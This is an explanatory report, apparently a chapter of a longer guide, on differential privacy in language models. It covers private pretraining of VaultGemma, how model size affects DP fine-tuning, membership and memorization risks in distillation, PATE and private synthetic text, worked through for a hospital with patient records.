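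The best models trained with differential privacy were far smaller than the usual rule suggests. With text from 100 million people and 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The gap matters more than the exact figure, because many combinations of settings came within 1% of the best loss and McKenna and colleagues plotted the smallest model among them. A somewhat larger model might do about as well.

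With differential privacy, additional computing power also stops helping much earlier. For 100 million people and ε = 1, going beyond about 10^20 operations brought little improvement, and the best model at that point had 114 million parameters. A larger batch dilutes the noise, but it also uses each person's text more often, so σ has to rise to keep the same ε, and eventually these effects roughly cancel. The developer then needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee to reduce the noise further without shortening training.

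For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio was typically 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter. Even at ε = 1,000, a guarantee so weak that it offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio behaved more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for training without differential privacy.

A developer who ignores this can waste most of their computing power. McKenna and colleagues compared three fixed setups, each using 10^19 operations and data from 10 million people. The one closest to the usual rule, with 335 million parameters, performed very poorly at most privacy levels. A developer who chose the best setup for each ε could match the best of the three with a fifth of the computing power.

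They estimated that training a billion-parameter model well would take text from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10^23 operations. Without privacy, about two billion examples could support a model with 20 billion parameters. These figures go beyond the sizes they tested, and BERT differs from models that write text. But Google later planned VaultGemma with a refined version of the method, which predicted the final loss to within 1%.

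### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma's weights in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues trained the model from scratch on the same text collection as Gemma 2, with differential privacy of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They kept the sequences short to allow larger batches, and used 2,048 of Google's own chips.

The model is small, but training it took a lot of computation. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, over 100,000 updates of about 518,000 sequences each. Using the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The same amount of computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

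Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B (a newer Google model of about the same size, trained without DP) and GPT-2 1.5B (an older OpenAI model). The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
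| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not given |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a text | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA | Recall of facts | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma scored below Gemma 3 1B on every test. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four answer choices, it did little better than guessing. GPT-2's score on that test looks odd because it is higher than Gemma 3's. Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier in their announcement, *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM*.

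DP probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe. The gap was largest on TriviaQA, perhaps because DP suppresses rare facts whether or not they are private. According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma essentially cannot supply a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many.

No developer appears to have released a larger language model pretrained with DP since then. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still presented VaultGemma as the proof that DP works at production scale.

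### Repeated text

Google's team found no memorized text in VaultGemma when it ran the usual 50-token test on about a million training samples, even counting near-copies that differed by up to 10%. Every Gemma model trained without DP showed detectable memorization.

But the guarantee applies to one 1,024-token sequence at a time. Some documents appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, and each copy counts as a separate record. The usual conversion multiplies ε by the number of copies, so for seven copies ε rises from 2 to 14, and the factor in the inequality rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million.

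Che and colleagues show that that conversion is somewhat too pessimistic. For scores between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct next word, they calculate how much training on a text can raise its expected score. At ε = 2, one copy can add at most 0.76. For seven copies, their formula still gives a limit above 0.99, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on the increase.

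In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi again used the 50-token test, applying it to VaultGemma with text that was likely to be repeated. They took about 14,500 passages that each occurred at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and had an opening with only one continuation in that collection.

| Model | Exact matches, one attempt |
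|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%. Some of VaultGemma's advantage over Gemma 2 2B may come from having fewer parameters, but Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma. Diwan and colleagues could not check which passages were in Google's training data, and a model can sometimes guess a familiar text. But in one case VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which looks random and would be practically impossible to guess.

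Researchers also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is". Two outputs contained details that they could match to a real person. They don't count this as proof of memorization, since they had no access to the training data.

Google's guarantee never covered information spread over several sequences, so none of this contradicts it. But if a hospital trained a model with ε = 2 for each letter, the guarantee for a patient with ten letters would weaken to ε = 20 by the usual conversion. Sinha and McKenna recommend user-level DP when a developer knows which records belong to whom. This treats everything from one person as a single record, so the limit covers all of it.

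### Size and the guarantee

McKenna and colleagues found that a smaller model usually makes better predictions for a given ε, dataset and amount of computing power. This result is about performance and doesn't imply that small models are private. If a developer trained a 100-million-parameter model and a 10-billion-parameter model to ε = 2 and the same δ, their formal guarantees would be equally strong, though the larger model might be much less useful. A small model trained without differential privacy, such as Llama 3.2 1B, has no such guarantee.

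Private pretraining also works poorly for narrow datasets, because its large batches require very many records. The 26,306 discharge summaries from the Munich hospital would fill only about a twentieth of one VaultGemma batch. McKenna and colleagues estimate that even 100 million contributors support a model with only about 114 million parameters at ε = 1.

Most organizations will therefore have to start with a model someone else has pretrained. In VaultGemma's model card, Google suggests fine-tuning the model on sensitive data when the pretraining data must not leak either. VaultGemma's guarantee does not cover the fine-tuning data, so the organization would have to fine-tune with DP to protect it. It could also fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model with DP, but this would not remove anything the model had already memorized.

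## When a pretrained model is fine-tuned privately, does size help or hurt?

In influential experiments from 2021 and 2022, larger pretrained models did better than smaller ones when fine-tuned under the same DP guarantee, and usually lost less performance to it. This happened even though DP fine-tuning uses the same clipping and noise as DP pretraining, so changing more parameters still means adding more noise. That added noise is a reason to choose the smallest model that can do the job. A 2025 paper found the opposite of those experiments, but differences in how the researchers trained their models could account for much of the disagreement.

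### The early results

In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, an open model that learned from web text by filling in missing words. They trained with ε = 6.7 and used four standard tests, each with about 60,000 to 400,000 training examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for "Base" (125 million parameters) and "Large" (355 million).

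| Test | Base, no DP | Base, DP | Loss | Large, no DP | Large, DP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 87.6 | 83.5 | 4.1 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 2.4 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 94.8 | 92.2 | 2.6 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 1.1 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 6.2 | 92.2 | 87.4 | 4.8 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.8 | 87.3 | 5.5 | 94.7 | 90.8 | 3.9 |

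The larger model scored higher without DP, and adding DP lowered its score less on every test. On MNLI and SST-2, it scored higher with DP than the smaller model did without it.

The pattern was weaker when models had to write text. On DART, a test of turning table entries into sentences, the team scored GPT-2 models by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale of 0 to 100. At ε = 6.8, the Medium model (345 million parameters) lost 5.1 points, Large (774 million) lost 4.4 and XL (1.5 billion) lost 4.3. The 0.1-point difference between Large and XL is too small to mean much. On E2E, a simpler test with restaurant descriptions, the private XL model scored slightly below the private Large one.

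Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, compared four sizes of GPT-2 and three models from the BERT and RoBERTa families. They chose the training settings on the smallest model of each type and reused them for the others, to avoid favouring the larger models. The larger models still did better on E2E, MNLI and five other tasks.

But a better score doesn't always mean a smaller loss from privacy. When the team trained GPT-2 models for conversation at ε = 8, the medium-sized model beat the smallest on both automatic measures. Its loss from privacy was smaller on perplexity (3.9 points against 5.1), which measures how poorly a model predicts text, but slightly larger on F1 (2.1 against 1.9), which measures word overlap with the real reply.

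Yu and colleagues also suggest that even their "large" models may have been too small to reach the point where the extra noise outweighs the benefit of size.

### Why more noise need not do more harm

One explanation is that a large model can be fine-tuned by changing very little of it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

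W′ = W + L × R

If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it contains about a million numbers. With a rank of 16, L is 1,024 by 16 and R is 16 by 1,024, so together they contain only 32,768. DP-SGD clips only the gradients of L and R and adds noise to them.

This shortens the noise considerably, because d in the formula for its relative length, σ × √d ÷ B, now counts only the trained parameters. For RoBERTa Large on MNLI, Yu and colleagues used σ = 0.65 and batches of 2,000. Training all 355 million parameters with these settings would give noise about 6 times as long as the clipping limit. They trained only 0.94% as many parameters, which reduces the ratio to about 0.6. Freezing the original weights also protects what the model learned in pretraining, because the noise affects only the trained parameters.

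LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Li, Tramèr and colleagues got similar results while training every parameter. Results also depend heavily on the training settings. Yu and colleagues got only 53.1% on MNLI when they trained all of RoBERTa Base with DP, while Li, Tramèr and colleagues got about 83% with the same model and a similar ε. Yu and colleagues later attributed their low score to badly chosen settings and problems with numerical precision. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches and a low learning rate (small steps at each update), but these settings work poorly with DP, and large batches with a high learning rate work much better.

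Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, offer an explanation that also covers full fine-tuning. If the model's error depends on only a few of the directions in which the parameters can move, most of the noise has little effect on the error.

To make this precise, they let G_k be the largest gradient that can remain after removing its k most important directions. If G_k shrinks at least as fast as k^(−c), for some c above ½, the extra error from private training is at most proportional to

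(√(ln(1/δ)) ÷ (ε × n))^(2c ÷ (1 + 2c))

where n is the number of training records. The number of parameters doesn't appear at all, so a larger model need not do worse. More records or a larger ε still help.

The proof covers only convex problems, which have a single valley for the optimizer to descend, and training a language model isn't one. So Li, Liu and colleagues also tested the idea on DistilRoBERTa, a compact version of RoBERTa. They trained about 7 million of its parameters to classify reviews at ε = 8, and it reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without DP. Then they recorded the gradients, found their main directions and trained the model again using only the part of each gradient along the top 100. They still added noise in all 7 million directions, but only about 1/265 of the noise's length lies within those 100, and the model recovered its original accuracy. This was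 one small model on one task, and they say it doesn't fully validate their theory.

This explains why a larger model need not do worse. It probably does better because of pretraining, since it usually starts with a better grasp of language and has less to learn from the private records. In experiments by Li, Tramèr and colleagues, fine-tuning a pretrained GPT-2 on E2E at ε = 8 gave a BLEU score of 63.2, while training the same architecture from scratch on the same records gave 24.2. This explanation also fits McKenna and colleagues' finding that small models are best for private pretraining, where the model has to learn everything from noisy updates.

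### A failure in larger models

In *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) found that DP-SGD worked reasonably well for Pythia 1B and Gemma 2B but poorly for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Training Llama 2 sometimes failed to converge on a good solution. They trained all of each model's parameters for 50 passes over simulated customer-service chats and synthetic biographies, and judged usefulness by how well each model predicted the non-sensitive words in new text.

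The four models come from different families, so they differ in more than size. The larger models also trained with smaller batches. On the customer-service data, the batch size was 8 for Pythia, 4 for Gemma and 2 for Llama 2. At the lowest noise setting, σ = 0.1, the noise by the standard formula is about 400 times the clipping limit for Pythia and about 4,200 times for Llama 2. Model size accounts for a factor of 2.6 in that increase, and the smaller batch for a factor of 4. Both noise ratios are far above the ratio of 6 for full training with Yu and colleagues' settings. Das and colleagues also used a low learning rate, which works poorly with small batches according to Li, Tramèr and colleagues.

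They also didn't compare the models at the same ε. They used the same σ for each one, which provides different privacy guarantees when batch sizes differ. Even their most useful setting, σ = 0.1, is very weak by the standard of Ertan and van Dijk's minimum, which falls to 0.1 only if a dataset contains about 5 × 10^21 batches. The results are a good warning about what happens when a model is so large that its owner has to use tiny batches, but they don't show that size itself caused the failure.

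Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, also argue that noise is especially harmful to large models, so they train only selected layers. To choose the layers, they first use a commercial model to write generic examples. They count how many private records are closest to each example, add noise to the totals, and use these to pick the examples most like the private data. They then test different sets of layers on those examples under worst-case noise, and train the best set on the private data.

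Their own comparison of sizes doesn't support the argument that motivated the method. Using 1,024 MNLI training records and ε = 5, they got the following accuracies:

| What they trained | DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa Base | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 57.5% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| LoRA | 53.7% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Selected layers | 59.8% | 72.0% | 79.7% |

Larger models did better with every method. The comparison includes no scores without differential privacy, so it can't show which model's performance dropped the most when privacy was added.

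Sha and colleagues' other results suggest that the choice of pretrained model can matter more than its size. When they trained all the parameters of OPT-350M, a text-generating model about as large as RoBERTa Large, it scored only 47.5% on MNLI at ε = 5. That was 30 points below RoBERTa Large and 10 below the much smaller DistilRoBERTa. LoRA wasn't reliably better than training all the parameters, which had the higher average score across four tasks in four of six combinations of model and ε.

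The main differences between the experiments are these:

| Experiment | Models compared | What the team trained | Privacy setting | Batch size | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | RoBERTa, 125 and 355 million; GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion | LoRA | ε = 6.0 to 6.8 | 128 to 2,000 | Did better on most tests and usually lost less |
| Li, Tramèr and colleagues | Several sizes of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa | All parameters | ε = 3 and 8 | Large | Did better |
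| Sha and colleagues | Three sizes of RoBERTa | All parameters, LoRA or selected layers | ε = 5 | 64 | Did better |
| Das and colleagues | Four models from different families, 1 to 7 billion | All parameters | Same σ, not same ε | 2 to 8 | Did worse |

The three experiments that compared related models at the same ε had consistent results, but none tested a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters. They therefore provide little evidence on whether an organization should prefer a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 3 billion.

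Das and colleagues also suggest using LoRA without added noise. In their tests on smaller models, this hid sensitive words in the training data about as well as DP-SGD did, but it worked less well than DP-SGD on larger models after long training. They prove that LoRA can't give a record more influence on an update than full fine-tuning would. But the proof sets no upper limit on that influence, so it provides no ε, and an unusual record could still stand out.

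### Private models and false statements

Accuracy on a classification test is weak evidence that a model will get facts right when it writes. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested factual accuracy in writing with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data stops in 2020. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that did not exist before then. They counted each 512-token stretch of text as one record for the privacy guarantee.

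They then asked the model to write each new article from its title. An automated tool split the model's articles into individual claims and checked each claim against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the tool judged correct.

| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
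| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The private models were significantly less accurate than the one trained without DP, except at ε = 16 on the AI articles, where the difference could be due to chance. The losses look small in absolute terms but are large relative to the gain from fine-tuning. On the AI articles, fine-tuning added 4.8 points without DP and 0.9 with ε = 16. With ε = 8, the model scored slightly lower than before fine-tuning, though that difference may be noise.

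The private models may have learned a little from the new AI articles, since a baseline fine-tuned without DP on older Wikipedia articles scored only 30.3% on them. On 250 older articles from GPT-J's pretraining data, the private and non-private models did not differ significantly. This suggests that DP mostly prevented the model from learning new facts and did not damage what it already knew.

Human readers found a similar pattern. In the better articles about AI, they judged 51% of claims correct for the model trained without DP and 43% for the one trained at ε = 16. The automated tool's judgments often differed from theirs on whether the source article supported a particular claim, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the overall direction.

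DP is supposed to stop a model from learning a fact that appears in only one record, but the model can still generate a false statement in its place. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP spread the model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes false alternatives more likely to appear. A fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it, and under stricter privacy guarantees the model failed to learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tested.

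Common performance measures can miss this problem. As measured by perplexity, the private models often predicted the text of the science articles better than the non-private model, but the articles they wrote were less accurate. The early GPT-2 results rely on perplexity and overlap with reference sentences, so they can't show whether larger private models also write more accurately.

The team also tested VaultGemma, whose developers used DP throughout pretraining. It wrote less accurate articles than Google's ordinary Gemma models, including one of about the same size. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released before the articles existed, was also less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that DP damages factual accuracy more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. But they fine-tuned only one size of model, so their results can't show whether the loss grows or shrinks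 as models get larger.

### The people in the pretraining data

Private fine-tuning does not remove anything the original model memorized from the web, so calling the finished model "private" can mislead people. Li, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments have this problem, and recommend building more carefully selected public datasets for pretraining.

Yu and colleagues reply that developers have already released these models, so any loss of privacy has already happened. That defence is reasonable for a hospital using an existing model, since anyone can download the same weights, but much weaker for a developer about to train a new model on the same kind of data. A larger model may also have memorized more of the web, so the hospital's patients could benefit from the better fine-tuning while other people bear more of the risk.

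Ramesh and colleagues, citing work by Tramèr and others, warn that the hospital's own guarantee no longer holds if the pretraining data already contains the private records. This overlap can also make private training look better than it is, because the model was already trained on the answers. Overlap should be rare for patients' letters that have never left the hospital, but it could easily happen with published case reports or leaked files.

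### What should a hospital with 20,000 records do?

Using DP is not in itself a good reason for the hospital to choose a smaller model. It should look for a model that already handles the language and task well and that it can train with large batches. A small model that performs poorly before fine-tuning is unlikely to catch up through noisy updates.

The hospital can use large batches even with limited memory by processing each batch a few records at a time, summing the clipped gradients and adding the noise once to the total. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa Large this way on a single graphics processor with batches of 2,000. LoRA needed 6.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 27.9 for full training. That saving may be a better reason to use LoRA than any gain in accuracy.

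However, large batches weaken privacy more when the hospital has only 20,000 records. A batch of 2,000 is about 0.5% of the MNLI training set but 10% of the hospital's records. Over the same number of updates, each hospital record would be used about twenty times as often as an MNLI example, so the hospital would need more noise or fewer updates to keep the same ε. It also needs a small δ, which would be 0.000025 for 20,000 records under the rule Li, Tramèr and colleagues used, 1 ÷ (2n).

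Trying several models on the same patients' data also weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so two training runs at ε = 4 give the same guarantee as one at ε = 8. The hospital can avoid much of this loss by comparing models and settings on public medical text first and using its own records only for the final run.

The accuracy the hospital can expect depends on the task. The results are encouraging for sorting letters into a few categories. RoBERTa Large scored 87.8% on MNLI when fine-tuned on almost 400,000 records at ε = 6.7, and about 80% when fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,024 records at ε = 5. The hospital's dataset is between these two in size, though clinical letters may be harder to classify than the sentences in MNLI.

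The GPT-J experiment is closer to the task of drafting discharge summaries, and more worrying. The hospital shouldn't rely on private fine-tuning to teach a model rare drug interactions or local treatment rules that appear in only a few letters. It should give the model the relevant documents with each request and check the draft against them.

The hospital should also test the model without any fine-tuning. In the GPT-J experiment, private training at ε = 8 did not clearly improve the model's results on the AI articles. If a larger general model can already do the job from written instructions, the hospital doesn't have to train on its patients' records at all.

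## Does distilling a large model into a small one protect the original data?

If the hospital does need to train on its records, it can use distillation. It trains a large "teacher" model on the records and keeps it private, then trains a small "student" model on the teacher's outputs and deploys the student. The student never processes a patient's letter, but it can still leak information from the records. In experiments, students usually leak less than their teachers, but some records remain almost as exposed as they were in the teacher. To get a privacy guarantee, the hospital also has to add noise.

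### How distillation works

In soft distillation, the developer runs the teacher and the student on the same text. At every position, each model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the student's loss measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

loss = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) ÷ q(w))

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three drug names could follow "The patient was prescribed". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is 0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.75) + 0.1 × ln(0.5), or about 0.09. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

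Ordinary training on the letter would use only the drug the doctor wrote, and would keep pushing the student's probability for it toward 1. In distillation, the target is the teacher's probability for that drug, here 0.6. But if the teacher has memorized the letter and gives the right drug a probability of 0.99, training the student on similar text can pass that high probability on to it.

In hard distillation, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. Developers have to use this method when the teacher runs behind an API that returns only text. Any passage that the teacher reproduces from its own training data then becomes part of the student's training data.

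### Can an attacker still detect who was in the data?

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested the idea that a student model protects the teacher's data because it learns only from the teacher's predictions. If the student has no other access to the records, the best possible attack on it provably can't beat the best possible attack on the teacher. But the proof doesn't establish how much weaker the attack on the student must be.

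The researchers trained image classifiers, a small GPT-2-style text model and simple models of shopping and hospital records. They split each dataset, using one part to train the teacher and the other to train the student. They then used versions of the LiRA attack to infer which records the teacher had trained on. Attacks on the students were less successful on average, but distillation gave many records almost no protection. For the 5% of records that benefited least, attack accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on the images and less than 4 on the hospital data.

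For example, the attack could tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, using predictions on ten other images. Two of the ten showed birds. The other eight had similar red colouring, and training on the parrot had made the teacher more likely to mistake them for birds. A student that learns from such predictions picks up information about the parrot photograph without ever processing it. The leakage was worse when the teacher's and the student's data shared near-duplicates.

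Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, found the same problem in language models. They trained teachers with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 5,500 questions and instructions with answers, then distilled them into students using a separate set of the same size. The best attacks on the teachers had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98. Attacks on the students had AUCs of up to 0.83, depending on the distillation method.

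Smaller students leaked less. The average AUC was 0.61 for a GPT-2 student with 774 million parameters and 0.58 for one with 124 million. But the smaller student kept less of the teacher's performance, 78% versus 86%. These teachers were almost completely exposed before distillation, so a hospital whose teacher model memorizes less might see less leakage from its student.

*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) concludes from 12 teacher–student pairs that distillation may weaken privacy, because the teachers protected their training records better than the students did. This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares the best possible attacks and assumes the student has no other access to the records. A particular attack can still work better on a student than on its teacher.

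In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies the probabilities the student should have used at each step. The teacher can also receive a reference answer that the student does not, such as a doctor's confidential annotation. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) attacked 15 small models trained this way on mathematics, medical questions and programming. On one mathematics model, the simple loss-based attack had an AUC of 0.516, barely better than guessing. Their own attack had an average AUC of 0.875 across all 15 models. It generates new answers from the student and looks for tokens that the student gives a higher probability than any of eight comparison models trained without the record does.

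A quick privacy check could therefore miss a serious leak. However, the attacker needs a lot of information, including the complete record and similar data to train the comparison models. The students had also trained on the question in each record, so the results don't show that the hidden answers alone exposed the records. *OP-Print* (2026) examines models that act as their own teachers and finds that the evidence that a record was in the training data is concentrated at uncertain points where the teacher corrects the output.

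Distillation offers much less protection for the data that the student itself trains on. If a hospital asks a frontier generalist to label its patients' letters, then trains a small model on the letters and labels, the letters become ordinary training data. Jagielski and colleagues tested this arrangement too, and their attack remained powerful even when the attacker had to build a substitute for the teacher.

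### Does the student repeat less text?

Distillation seems to reduce word-for-word memorization more reliably. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same million passages of web text: a large teacher, a small student trained by soft distillation, and a model the same size as the student trained directly on the text. The table shows the share of passages that each model reproduced in the usual 50-token extraction test.

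| Model family | Teacher | Small model trained directly | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (12 billion to 1.4 billion parameters) | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| OLMo-2 (7 billion to 1 billion) | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3 (8 billion to 1.7 billion) | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The students also predicted new text better than the directly trained models did. Borkar and colleagues attribute both results to the difference in training targets. Direct training forces a small model to give a high probability to the exact wording of passages it can't otherwise predict, while distillation allows the student to remain uncertain about them.

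The passages that the Pythia student still memorized were mostly easy to memorize. The teacher and the directly trained small model had both memorized 676 of the 706. The passages were unusually predictable and compressed well, which suggests repetitive text. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the directly trained small model had not, and the student memorized only 18 of these. A new student distilled without the 706 passages memorized only four.

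A developer can identify such passages before distillation. In testing, a simple classifier found all of them using only the teacher's predictions and the compressed length of the text. Its precision was 99.4% when a quarter of the test passages were memorized. At the same false-positive rate, it would also flag about 2,000 harmless passages in the full set of one million, few enough for a developer to discard without much loss.

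Hard distillation gave the same overall rate, 0.07%, but the student inherited 50 passages that only the teacher had memorized, compared with 18 for soft distillation. The soft student trained on the same passages as the teacher, and the hard student trained on the first 50 tokens of each passage followed by the teacher's continuation, so neither experiment tested a student that never saw the original text.

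In machine translation, by contrast, distillation has increased memorization of the original data. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on original sentences paired with the teacher's translations. These students reproduced 3.4% more of the human translations exactly than models of the same size trained on the human translations themselves. Of the translations they reproduced, the share they could complete from at most three-quarters of the source sentence was 57% higher. The teacher's output contained only 18.4% of the human translations. The students were small translation models that learned from the teacher's single best output, which may partly explain why these results differ from those of Borkar and colleagues.

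Different attacks also expose different records. Distilled language models mainly repeat predictable text, while membership attacks tend to work best on unusual examples. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the tasks with the most word-for-word memorization, classification and answering questions about a supplied text, had some of the lowest membership risks. So, as with directly trained models, failing to extract text from a distilled model doesn't rule out membership inference.

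### A vote with noise

Distillation can come with a proof of privacy if no single teacher decides what the student learns. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE, which works as follows:

1. Divide the private records into separate groups and train one teacher on each.
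2. Show every teacher the same public, unlabelled example and count their votes for each possible label.
3. Add an independent random number to each count.
4. Release only the label with the highest noisy count.
5. Train the student on public examples with these labels, and never release the teachers.

Changing one record affects at most one teacher and so moves at most one vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. The random numbers come from a Laplace distribution with density proportional to e^(−γ|x|), so changing one count by 1 changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^γ. With two counts changing, the factor is at most e^(2γ), so each answer satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2γ and δ = 0. The proof holds however much the affected teacher changes, so if all of a patient's letters are in one group, the guarantee covers the patient, not just one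 letter.

Suppose 250 teachers have to decide whether a public sample letter is urgent or routine, and γ is 0.05. If "urgent" leads, the chance that the noise makes "routine" win is

(2 + γ × lead) ÷ (4 × e^(γ × lead))

For a vote of 215 to 35, the lead is 180 and γ × lead is 9, so the chance is 11 ÷ (4 × 8,103), or about 0.034%. The table shows what happens if changing one patient's records makes one teacher switch to "routine".

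| Votes for urgent and routine | Chance that "routine" wins | Chance after one teacher switches |
|---|---|---|
| 215 and 35 | 0.034% | 0.037% |
| 126 and 124 | 47.5% | 50% |

In the first vote, the released answer is almost always "urgent" with or without the change, so it reveals very little. In the second, one switched vote would create a tie, but the noise makes the change hard to detect. The answer to a close vote is also nearly random, so the student learns almost nothing useful from it.

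Every answer uses some of the privacy budget. By simple addition, 100 answers at ε = 0.1 would give a total of 10. Papernot and colleagues used a more precise calculation that charges less for clear votes, and reported ε = 2.04 for a student that learned to read handwritten digits from 100 answers. It was 98.0% accurate, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy. (The calculated ε itself depends on the private votes, so it needs a little noise before publication. The reported figure leaves this out.)

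In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) used less of the privacy budget by giving no answer when too few teachers agreed. They also replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which is less likely to produce extreme values. On a harder task with 150 printed symbols and 5,000 teachers, the student reached 75.5% accuracy at ε = 2.03, compared with 82.2% without privacy protection.

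As with DP-SGD, the guarantee doesn't depend on the student's size or on keeping its weights secret. But PATE needs a lot of private data. If the Munich hospital divided its 26,306 discharge summaries among 250 teachers, each would get about 105. Generating text is also harder than choosing a label, because the teachers must agree on each token from a large vocabulary. *Hot PATE* (2023) adapts the method by combining the teachers' probabilities at each token in a way meant to preserve the variety of the original records.

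### Synthetic text with a guarantee

A large model trained with differential privacy (DP) can also generate synthetic records for training a small model. In *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model on sensitive data with DP, sampled new text from it, and trained other models on that text without DP. This method adds noise only while training the large model, which may tolerate it better than the small one would.

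Training the small model can't weaken the guarantee. Let A(D) be the synthetic text produced from the private dataset D, and let g be whatever the hospital does with that text, such as training a student. For any set O of possible students, let S be the set of synthetic texts that would lead to a student in O. Then

Pr[g(A(D)) ∈ O] = Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(A(D′)) ∈ O] + δ

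The student's guarantee is therefore at least as strong as the text's. If g involves random choices, the inequality holds for each possible set of choices and so for their average. But the argument fails if g uses the real records again. For example, the hospital can't compare the synthetic letters with real ones and keep the closest matches without using more of its privacy budget.

In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that staff can read, correct and label such text, and reuse it for several models. They also warn against assuming that all synthetic data is private, since a model fine-tuned without DP can write near-copies of real letters. They consider an ε below 10 reasonable, and say that fine-tuning a language model with DP typically takes at least tens of thousands of protected units. The 26,306 summaries might be enough, but user-level DP would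 leave fewer units if some patients have several.

Other methods avoid fine-tuning the large model directly on private records:

- Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, put real records in the model's prompt and apply DP to its choice of each token. They generated thousands of examples, where earlier work of this kind had managed fewer than ten.
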